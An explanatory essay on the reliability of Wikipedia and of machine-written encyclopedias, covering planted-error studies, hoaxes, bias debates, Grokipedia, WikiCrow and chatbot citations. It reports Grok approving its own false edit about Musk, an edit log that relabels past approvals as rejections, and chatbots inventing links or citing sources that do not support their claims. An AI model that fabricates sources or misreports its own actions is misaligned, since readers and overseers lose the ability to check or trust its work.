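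An encyclopedia that relies on published sources can repeat their errors. In 2012 the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse wrote in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* about trying to correct Wikipedia's article on the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The article said the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing, which Messer-Kruse knew from the trial records was false. Other editors correctly followed the rules and removed his correction because most published histories disagreed with it. An encyclopedia that anyone can edit would be less reliable if it accepted every stranger who claimed to have seen the documents, but here the rules excluded a historian who had seen them.

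### Why some errors last

A simple model shows how an encyclopedia can contain few errors even though people add new ones every day:

standing errors = errors added per day ÷ share removed per day

If people add 10 errors a day and others remove 20% of the standing errors each day, the total settles at 50, where removals also come to 10 a day. An encyclopedia that started with no errors would have 10 after one day, 18 after two and about 45 after ten. If editors removed 40% a day, the total would settle at 25. The Portuguese ban was meant to reduce the number of errors added, while patrols and watchlists raise the share removed.

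Some errors are much harder to find than others, which the model leaves out. Suppose that eight of the ten errors added each day are crude and two are plausible, and that each day editors remove 80% of the crude errors but only 1% of the plausible ones. The crude errors settle at 10 and the plausible ones at 200. Plausible errors are then a fifth of what people add but about 95% of what a reader could find, so better filters for obscenities would hardly change the total.

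Errors also last longer on pages that few people read. Suppose one page view in 10,000 leads somebody to correct a particular error. On a page with 5,000 views a day, the error will last about two days on average. On a page with five views a day, it will last about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. Both pages get about 10,000 views before the correction, so an error that stood for years has not necessarily misled more people than one that stood for a weekend. But if both pages pick up errors at the same rate, a reader of the less popular page is far more likely to encounter an error.

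### Planting errors to see who notices

For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), Magnus added 36 small falsehoods to articles about philosophers in November and December 2007 and watched each for 48 hours to see whether other users would correct it. According to the raw data in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, they removed 15, flagged three as doubtful and left 18 alone. Some people who found one falsehood looked up other edits from the same address and undid those too, so not every removal was a separate discovery. Magnus's adjusted count, which allows for this, is 10 out of 28, a little over a third.

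Editors who noticed a falsehood responded quickly. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. Users removed or flagged 18 falsehoods, 16 of them within nine hours. If they had kept up that pace, they would have caught about 18 of the remaining 20 by the end of the two days, but they caught only two. The falsehoods that escaped notice in the first few hours were apparently much harder to find, as the version of the model with two kinds of error would predict.

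Users tended to remove lurid claims, such as that Hegel ran naked through a foyer while chanting the Lord's Prayer, or that Wittgenstein was fined for misusing strychnine on squirrels. They left alone the claims that Leibniz used a shorthand based on binary numbers and that Popper lived on a cooperative farm. But an odder claim, that Bertrand Russell published a volume of poems as "Christian Bellows", also survived. A claim that Hume wrestled with local sportsmen had been up for almost 52 hours when a vandal filled part of the article with obscene nonsense. The user who cleaned that up noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later.

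Less systematic tests gave more extreme results. Magnus describes how Alex Halavais used one account to add 13 false claims to various articles in 2004. All 13 were removed within three hours because a user spotted the account. Dan Tynan added a harmless invented fact to a technology executive's biography, and it survived three months and nearly 200 edits. This is a reason not to judge an article by how often people have edited it, since someone who adds a paragraph or fixes a comma hasn't necessarily read the rest, let alone checked it.

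Magnus repeated the experiment in 2023. By then Wikipedia had different editors and far more automatic tools, but *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports "surprisingly similar results". Both studies were small and, by Magnus's own account, crude. Still, they suggest that the improvements since 2008 have done more to stop obvious vandalism than to stop subtle, believable falsehoods.

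A claim can become unreliable without anyone editing the article. When a journal retracts a paper that the article cites, patrollers have no new edit to review, and none appears on watchlists. Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English Wikipedia. In 28.4% of cases, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. The others needed correction, usually because somebody had added the citation before the retraction, and they remained uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors corrected citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. They were slower to correct citations of papers that other scientists had cited often.

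Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when editors removed it or added a warning in the main text. A notice in the footnotes didn't count, so some citations they counted as uncorrected did carry a warning. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives median delays of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The long delay in the health sciences is worrying because a patient is more likely to act on a retracted medical paper than on a retracted physics paper.

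### Comparing encyclopedias

In December 2005, Nature published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its news staff chose 50 scientific subjects and sent both encyclopedias' articles on each one to an expert, without saying which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. The articles on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had the most errors, with the historian Michael Gordin identifying 19 in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica. Wikipedia's errors included calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th.

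Britannica called the study worthless and demanded a retraction. It complained that some of the reviewed text came from its yearbook or its student encyclopedia, and that one reviewer had judged its 6,000-word article on lipids by the 350-word introduction. It also complained that *Nature* had treated reviewers' opinions as facts. One reviewer marked the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone as a mistake, though it was correct. Britannica also objected to the headline's claim that Wikipedia "comes close", since *Nature* had counted a third more inaccuracies in Wikipedia than in Britannica.

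Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what the two websites offered on each subject, and had used excerpts from both. It admitted it hadn't checked the reviewers' claims, but said any mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias alike, since the reviewers didn't know which one an article came from. It added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

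*Nature*'s answer about the reviewers is convincing. If Britannica's staff could explain away dozens of its alleged errors, equally determined Wikipedians could probably have explained away some of theirs. The answer about excerpts is weaker, because an excerpt can make a complete article seem to omit something, and *Nature* didn't say how often it had shortened each encyclopedia's articles. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many errors either encyclopedia contained, but they are reasonable evidence that Wikipedia's science articles were somewhat, though not hugely, worse than Britannica's.

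Wikipedia's articles also varied more in accuracy than Britannica's, which the average does not show. Magnus calculated from *Nature*'s data that Wikipedia had more articles with no errors than Britannica did, but also two that were worse than Britannica's worst. One would expect this when paid staff look over every Britannica article, while each Wikipedia article depends on who happens to take an interest in it.

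Later studies have mostly examined one subject at a time. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) checked the German Wikipedia for facts about 100 drugs that appeared in both of two German pharmacology textbooks. The articles contained 83.8% of these facts, and their drug information was 99.7% accurate. They were least complete on how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, with only 68% of the facts. A similar check of 50 drugs in the English edition found 93.1% of the facts.

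These articles averaged 143 editors each, so they are not typical of Wikipedia. The method also tested only facts that both textbooks contained, so it would have missed false statements about anything else. In an earlier study that Kräenbring and colleagues cite, Clauson and colleagues found that Wikipedia had answers to only 40% of a set of drug questions, compared with 82.5% for a professional database, partly because Wikipedia's guidelines discourage editors from giving detailed doses. In both studies, Wikipedia's main weakness was missing information.

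History seems to be harder to get right than pharmacology. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions within the English Wikipedia. They took 700 facts at random and used a system built on a language model to search for statements that conflicted with them. The system found 44 possible conflicts, and people confirmed 23. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the English Wikipedia's facts, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, contradict another fact in it. The rate was about three times as high in history articles as in mathematics articles.

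For example, one article correctly says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title connected with Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. In a larger collection of contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and 42% of those numbers were off by one, often in a date. At least one statement in each contradiction must be wrong. But the method can't detect an error that appears only once, or one that several articles repeat, so it reveals little about the total number of errors. It also covers only one language edition. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that volunteers write the more than 300 editions independently, and that the editions can disagree with one another.

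### Hoaxes and a captured edition

In May 2005 someone added to Wikipedia a biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely said that people had briefly suspected him of involvement in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. A few days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early", which made the text more presentable, but left the accusation in place. The page was new and hardly anyone was watching it, so the accusation stood for about four months, until a friend of Seigenthaler's came across it. The writer, a manager at a delivery company in Nashville, said it was a joke to fool a colleague.

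Seigenthaler's complaint in *USA Today* led to lasting changes. According to Techdirt (2020), Wikipedia restricted the creation of new pages to registered users and adopted a special policy on biographies of living people. Under that policy, editors must immediately remove damaging claims that lack a good source. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post about repeating the planted-error experiment, Magnus recalls a talk by the computer scientist Jim Hendler, who compared the early alarm about Wikipedia with the alarm about chatbots. Hendler noted that Wikipedia's culture and practices changed to meet some of the complaints, so people didn't just lower their standards. Magnus adds that ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. Its developer does, but a user who finds a mistake can't join the staff and propose a new rule.

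Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied hoax articles from throughout Wikipedia's history and found that editors caught most of them quickly, but a few survived for a long time and spread to other websites. One of the most successful hoaxers was a woman who wrote for the Chinese Wikipedia under the name Zhemao. Over about a decade she invented a good deal of medieval Russian history, including wars and a great silver mine at Kashin, in more than 200 articles. In 2022 the novelist Yifan, looking for material for a book, tried to follow up the silver mine and found that the sources didn't support it. Zhemao apologised, admitting that she couldn't read Russian and had made things up to fill gaps in what she understood.

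Her articles were long, calm and full of footnotes to Russian books that few Chinese editors could read. The articles also supported one another. She had claimed to be a scholar of Russian history, and other editors admired her work, which made them less likely to check it. Her reputation mainly protected her lies, as a very good reputation does in the model by Mathevet and colleagues.

The Croatian Wikipedia had a worse problem, because the people responsible for fixing errors were causing them. For about a decade, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the site. Its articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha regime, which ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany. Editors who objected risked having their changes undone and their accounts blocked. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use the site. In 2020 the wider Wikipedia community banned a leading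 member of the group, and a Wikimedia Foundation assessment published the next year confirmed much of what critics had said.

All the usual steps, including patrols, reversals, protection and blocks, still operated, but the group used them to remove corrections. Shi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and others on how a few users can gain control of a small language edition in this way. Gaining control is much harder on the English Wikipedia, where thousands of people with different views share the work. The owner of a private publisher could distort an encyclopedia even more easily than a small group of users could, although readers would know who was responsible.

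### Sanger's charge of political bias

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and left in 2002, argues that the English edition has also gone wrong, though less crudely. He says the original neutrality policy required editors to describe a dispute without saying which side was right. The current policy warns against "false balance" between mainstream and fringe views. Sanger objects that this makes editors pick a side while calling the result neutral, and says Wikipedia is now full of bias in favour of the political left and the establishment.

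The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) summarises a study by the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson of 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism. Steinsson graded the articles' introductions from 2001 to 2020 and found that editors had gradually reinterpreted the neutrality rule, with large effects throughout the encyclopedia. Editors became much more willing to say that fringe claims were false. Steinsson regards this change as a reason for Wikipedia's success rather than a betrayal of neutrality.

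Whether an article should take a side depends on the subject. An article on homeopathy would be less accurate if it left out whether the treatment works, because the evidence is clear. But no experiment could settle whether abortion is ethical, and an article that took a side would be presenting a moral opinion as fact. Many political articles mix factual and moral questions, so an editor can move from one to the other without noticing.

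Wales denies that activists have taken over Wikipedia. He defends its preference for established sources, and argued in interviews in 2025 that telling conservatives the site is hostile to them may keep away the thoughtful ones it needs. But he doesn't claim that it is always neutral. In November 2025 he criticised the "Gaza genocide" article for stating a contested conclusion as fact, and many editors disagreed with him. His reply to Sanger is good but incomplete, because inviting people to join won't help much if existing editors undo their work.

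Wikipedia's rules also deal poorly with biased editors who are patient and polite. The SPLC, an American group that tracks extremism, describes what Wikipedians call "civil POV" (for point of view), in which editors push an article in one direction while staying polite and following the site's norms. Administrators find these editors hard to discipline because the rules focus more on conduct than on content. The SPLC was worried about the far right, but editors on any side can do this.

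In a 2018 study, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the political slant of Wikipedia and Britannica. They took nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and counted phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's, but the difference shrank in articles with many revisions and was small once they allowed for the greater length of Wikipedia's articles. Phrase counts are only a rough measure of bias, since an article can use neutral words and still leave out one side's best argument. But the result gives some support to both Sanger's claim that Wikipedia was slanted and Wales's claim that more editing reduces the slant.

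### Fallis's defence

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (2008) that people are probably better informed because Wikipedia exists. Studies such as *Nature*'s suggested that it was nearly as reliable as a traditional encyclopedia, but Fallis thought Britannica was too high a standard. Without Wikipedia, he argued, most people would use whatever free websites came up in a search rather than go to a library, and most of those websites were worse.

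Fallis also argued that we want more from a source than reliability. Wikipedia answers more questions than its rivals, answers them quickly and reaches more people. Magnus gives the example of the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski, who had an article in Wikipedia but none in Britannica. Readers who looked him up in Britannica would not have been misled, but they would not have learned anything about him either.

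Suppose a reader has 100 questions, and that Britannica answers 40 of them and is right 98% of the time, while Wikipedia answers 90 and is right 95% of the time. A reader who believes every answer will get about 39 true answers and one false one from Britannica, and about 85 true answers and four or five false ones from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is clearly better for satisfying curiosity, but when a wrong answer could poison somebody, 46 extra true answers might not justify four extra false ones.

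Fallis's argument is strongest as a defence of having Wikipedia at all. It is less helpful to someone reading a single article, who needs to know how reliable that article is rather than how reliable Wikipedia is on average. Many knowledgeable people have probably read a popular article on a common drug, but an article on a medieval silver mine may have had no knowledgeable reader except its author.

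## An encyclopedia written by a language model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, decides which reader corrections to accept, and makes the changes. The site has no volunteers who might recognise a wrong date. By August 2026 it listed more than 6 million articles, which probably makes it the largest test so far of what is left of an encyclopedia when a model replaces the editors.

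*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Musk, who considers Wikipedia too liberal, said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Wikipedia's licence permits this. *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* (Harrison) cites a Cornell Tech study in which 56% of the entries carried a notice crediting Wikipedia for adapted text. When one of those entries is right, Wikipedia's volunteers may deserve the credit rather than the model.

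### How the model handles corrections

A reader who spots a mistake on Grokipedia can highlight the passage and fill in a form. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion, and a public log on each article records the outcome. There is no talk page where others can join in. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, but popular pages still weren't kept current. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* (Gildersleve, 2025) reports that Grok approved one change to Donald Trump's entry in the three weeks to mid-November 2025. Wikipedia's article on Trump changed 185 times in the same period, although only the site's most experienced editors may edit it.

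Grok also reviews edits that it has suggested itself. In February, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported an analysis of the edit log by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Grok's own suggestions had jumped in December and made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70% of people's suggestions. In one case it proposed adding a quarrel between a congresswoman and a television host to her entry, then rejected the edit as too trivial. In another, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the newly released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein never mentioned him, although they mentioned him several times.

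The model rejected a third of its own suggestions, but that rate alone doesn't show that its review made the encyclopedia more accurate. Suppose that 20 out of 100 suggestions are false. A reviewer who rejected a third of the 100 at random would accept about 67, and about 13 of those would be false, which is still one in five. Review improves accuracy only if it rejects false suggestions at a higher rate than true ones. A model that has just produced a falsehood may well judge it plausible when reviewing it.

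People who found mistakes about themselves had mixed experiences. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found an accusation in her entry that her former team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she traces the accusation to a false claim that a writer had put into the congressional record. She reported the error to Grok, and the entry changed about two weeks later.

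An invented event is even harder to correct, because nobody publishes a report that it didn't happen. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage (2026) explains that his Grokipedia entry had the basic facts of his career right but also described episodes and articles that did not exist. His blog post gave others something to cite. His follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026), describes how an experienced Wikipedia editor using the pseudonym Belmont pointed Grok to the post and asked it to confirm and correct the errors. On Wikipedia, an editor could have deleted the inventions for lack of a source.

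### The site stops updating

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Ronald Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a routine fact, that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested it, and all of the requests were still waiting.

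DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. Decisions on the edits had stopped around April 24, and 13,002 suggestions were still in the queue. Grok might have been changing articles without using the queue, so they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date. The body text had not changed in any of them.

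A surge of bad suggestions does not seem to explain the halt. In the sample, 97% of suggestions were labeled as factual updates, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of those before April, although the label doesn't guarantee accuracy. Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before a backlog of readers' suggestions began to build. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a big revision or had given up on the project.

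They also found that the log no longer reliably shows how often Grok accepts corrections. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to a particular passage, and an apparent mass rewrite on March 14 removed many of those passages. The log then relabelled past approvals as rejections, with a message that the highlighted section could not be found. The Tow Center's copy of the log shows that Grok approved ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in launch week. The current log lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

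Updating resumed in late September, according to Adair. For about five months, nobody had been correcting the encyclopedia, and the site had not told its readers. Thirteen people had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6% of all those from humans, but none of them could edit the articles themselves. On Wikipedia, the remaining editors could keep making corrections even if the thirteen busiest left.

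### Counting the mistakes

Bill Adair teaches journalism at Duke University and founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grokipedia has two articles under his name, and both are labeled as fact-checked by Grok. One of them confuses him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002, and describes that man's long career in minor-league baseball before the journalist's Pulitzer Prize.

The other article really is about the journalist. He counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article on him. The difference in length doesn't account for this, because at Grokipedia's rate of one error for every 175 words, Wikipedia's article would have had four. This is only one biography, but few people are better placed to check it than its subject.

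Only seven of the 32 errors looked like pure inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won. A model that never invented details could still have made the other 25. In the baseball article, for example, most of the details were presumably true of one Bill Adair or the other. Training a model to say "I don't know" would not help much there, because the model had found plenty of information and attached it to the wrong man.

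Fact-checkers make mistakes too. PolitiFact (2025) compared Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's and found that the added text was often unsupported or had no citation. One of its examples was a sentence saying that the Nobel Prize in Physics is traditionally presented first. PolitiFact called the sentence misleading, but it was right, and PolitiFact published a correction in December. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield treats the episode as a sign that people underrate what AI can do. One sentence can't establish that, but it shows that an error count depends on who does the counting, as Britannica complained when *Nature* counted its errors.

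### Sources and political slant

Within days of the launch, the Cornell Tech researcher Hal Triedman downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had many more citations, including some to conversations with the Grok chatbot. About 6% of the citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable. That is twice Wikipedia's share, according to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. The unreliable sources included the white nationalist forum Stormfront, which was cited 42 times.

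The difference was larger on controversial subjects, where 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cited at least one source that Wikipedia rates as generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's pages. Some of this gap could come from length, since a page with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If Wikipedia's pages had twice as many citations of the same quality, the share with no such source would fall from 47% to about 22% (0.47 × 0.47), and 78% would have at least one. But length can't explain the gap for sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted. Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's controversial pages relied on them, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's, and doubling the citations would only raise that 2% to about 4%.

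Musk and Larry Sanger would object that these ratings come from Wikipedia's editors, whose judgement they dispute. This objection has some force for ratings of partisan newspapers, but very little for the rating of Stormfront, which hardly anyone outside the far right would defend as a source for an encyclopedia.

Political slant is harder to measure. An earlier study described in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A program estimated how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography seemed to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's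 for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats.

Koch and Posztos then used congressional voting records to place 1,022 of these politicians on a scale from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). The fitted relationship was:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × position on the scale

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, because it moves the most liberal politicians left and the most conservative ones right. This is true, but the formula also includes a general shift to the right, so a Republican at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves only 0.05 to the left.

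The program can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing what the politician believes. Wikipedia's biography of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, reports that he signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program's rating of the author changed from almost certainly not supporting conservatives to almost certainly supporting them. But the phrase may well be accurate, and an editor could defend including it.

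Musk's ownership is an obvious possible explanation, since a *New York Times* analysis found that he had previously had some of Grok's answers changed. Ryan McGrady, a researcher quoted by CJR, calls Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Koch and Posztos looked for favouritism by comparing 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily with 31 in similarly contested races without its money. The shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the comparison could have missed modest favouritism.

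### What machine-written articles do well

Adair also thought Grokipedia's model was good at finding details on obscure websites, and that some of its articles had context that Wikipedia's lacked. Wikipedia's article about him was accurate but dwelt on minor events in his career, skimped on larger ones and included no criticism of his work. He had left it alone because of the rule against editing one's own biography. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger also wrote that the articles were mostly substantial and that readers could learn a lot from them, along with some false things, including the reason Grokipedia gave for his conversion to Christianity.

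The best evidence that a machine can write good reference articles comes from a 2024 experiment with a different system, PaperQA2. Its language model searches for scientific papers, ranks and summarises the relevant passages, follows citations, and writes an answer from what it has found. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) combined several such answers into articles about human genes and called the result WikiCrow. They generated 240 articles on genes that already had a proper Wikipedia article. Experts graded 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which source each came from.

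| Share of statements | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited source does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

An uncited statement isn't necessarily a fault under Wikipedia's rules. Among cited statements, the source supported 86.1% of WikiCrow's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Some of the unsupported statements were true but had the wrong footnote. The researchers counted 12 statements in WikiCrow and 26 in Wikipedia that went beyond or contradicted their sources. The researchers built WikiCrow themselves, but the main result is hard to dismiss because the experts' grading was blind.

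Genes are probably an easier subject than politicians or journalists, because the useful sources are mostly scientific papers and the names are more distinctive than "Bill Adair". Wikipedia also covers genes poorly. *WikiCrow*, by FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built the system, counted 19,255 human genes that code for proteins, of which only 3,639 had more than a stub on Wikipedia. At the experiment's average cost of $4.48 an article, drafting the other 15,616 would cost about $70,000.

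In a later test, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million articles from memory. It started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects linked in it. A second model broke articles into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% could not be settled from Wikipedia.

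Those unsettled claims may be obscure truths or plausible inventions. If the second model judged the rest correctly, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 32%, which is too wide a range to help readers decide whether to rely on the articles. A public version, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), displays the verdict on each audited claim, so readers can see which ones are unconfirmed. This is much more useful than Grokipedia's label stating that Grok has checked the whole article.

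### Faults that another publisher could avoid

Saeed and Razniewski also compared their articles with Grokipedia's on 1,000 subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often. Their own articles were more factual, and the text was much less like Wikipedia's. The judge was a model, and an encyclopedia full of obscure details may do badly on such a test because the judge can't confirm them. Still, the result suggests that Grokipedia's errors aren't simply due to machine writing, since a small model with no access to sources scored better.

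The worst problems with Grokipedia's upkeep come from xAI's choices, not from language models. xAI could have kept a permanent record of every version, told readers when it stopped making corrections, and hired somebody to hear appeals. It could also have refused to cite Stormfront. WikiCrow's results suggest that a publisher can get well-supported articles from a model by restricting it to good sources, at least in a field with plenty of published research.

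Other faults would be harder to remove. A model's mistakes still read smoothly, and no author remembers where a doubtful sentence came from. A different model could review the text, though it might make some of the same mistakes. People could also review it. Spending half an hour on each of 6 million articles would take 3 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 1,500 people. A large company could pay for that, but would lose much of the saving that made a machine-written encyclopedia attractive.

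Having one author also changes the pattern of mistakes. A model that tends to merge people who share a name may do so in thousands of biographies. Its publisher can then search for that error everywhere and correct every case together, which is harder when thousands of volunteers have each made different mistakes. This helps only if the publisher keeps checking for errors, and xAI apparently did not do so for five months.

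It isn't clear whether the political stretching is specific to Grok, because Koch and Posztos did not test a model from another company. They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which another company's model might also do.

### Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

Wikipedia's volunteers have become steadily stricter about language models. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation halted a trial of machine-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected that mistakes would damage the site's credibility. In August, the English edition adopted a rule for quickly deleting machine-written pages, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A guideline of November 24, quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use language models to write new articles "from scratch" but did not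 cover their use on existing articles.

The current rule dates from March 20, 2026, when editors approved it by 40 votes to 2. It prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another edition if they know both languages well enough to check the translation. NDTV's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Text In Articles Over 'Core Content Policy' Violations* quotes a further warning that a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. Because some people naturally write like a chatbot, the rule requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone is punished.

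The stated reason for the ban is that machine-written text often breaks Wikipedia's main content policies. Editors also had a practical reason. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, said they were "being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with such text (Futurism, *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content*). In early March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu pointed out that an agent can work all day and night and so cause far more disruption than a person (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

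This argument holds even if machines are as accurate as people. Editors can undo vandalism quickly, but a model can take seconds to write a page of plausible text that takes a volunteer an hour to check. In the encyclopedia described earlier, 10 errors were added a day, editors removed 20% of the errors each day, and the total settled at 50. If machine-written text doubles the number of errors added, and the extra checking halves the share that editors can remove, the total settles at 20 ÷ 0.1, or 200, which is four times as many.

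Better models would weaken this argument, and models have been improving. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales acknowledged in June 2026 that newer models invent less, but still called the problem "very, very bad". He did not think AI was reliable enough to edit articles directly. That was a reasonable position for an encyclopedia with few people available to check text, but the rule applies equally to text that is easy to check. It would forbid WikiCrow's articles even for genes that have no Wikipedia article. A volunteer would have to read the papers they cite and write the article without the model.

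## Citations as a way to check a claim

WikiCrow's gene articles are fairly easy to check because nearly every sentence cites a scientific paper. A reader who doubts a sentence can open the cited paper without knowing anything about the program that wrote the article. Footnotes in books work the same way. If a historian dates a treaty to 1894 and cites a page in a published collection of treaties, the reader no longer has to rely on the historian's memory. The collection's editors are then responsible for the date, and the historian is responsible mainly for copying it correctly.

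Footnotes can also make writers more careful, even if hardly anyone looks them up. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a particular source. If 5,000 people read the page, the chance that at least one of them opens it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With 500 readers it is about 39%, which is still high enough to worry a historian who cares about their reputation.

This deterrent works only if readers can check the cited source. Zhemao cited Russian books that few Chinese editors could read, and her inventions lasted about a decade. A chatbot's answer often has only one reader, so at the same rate the chance that anyone opens a given source is one in 1,000. The chatbot also has no reputation to lose if that reader finds that the source doesn't support the claim.

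### Answers from memory and answers from documents

A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and who passed it on. A model that answers from what it stored during training, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge, has no such record, because nothing in the finished model shows which documents led to the answer "1944". If a user asks for a source, the model produces a plausible reference by the same process that produced the answer. That reference may not exist, as with the court cases ChatGPT invented.

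When a chatbot searches before answering, the service can record which pages it supplied to the model, but that record doesn't show which page, if any, a particular sentence came from. The model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and cite one of the supplied pages for it, much as people cite books they haven't read. In both cases, a reader can find out whether the source supports the sentence only by comparing the two.

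### How citations go wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected many examples in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU/BBC, 2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, then compared the answers with the sources they cited.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, some links that looked genuine but were invented. NRK worried that when such a link pointed to a broadcaster's own site, readers might think the broadcaster had quietly removed an article on a divisive subject. An invented link is the easiest failure to detect, because the reader only has to click it.

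A citation can point to a real source that doesn't contain the claim. Perplexity said that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited doesn't contain that description. In May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope, and for details of his election it cited Wikipedia's article about Yle. Yle's journalists called references like this "ceremonial citations".

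Citation errors are harder to notice when the source covers the same subject as the claim but doesn't support it. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A reader who skims that page will see both tariffs and fentanyl mentioned, and may assume that it supports the claim.

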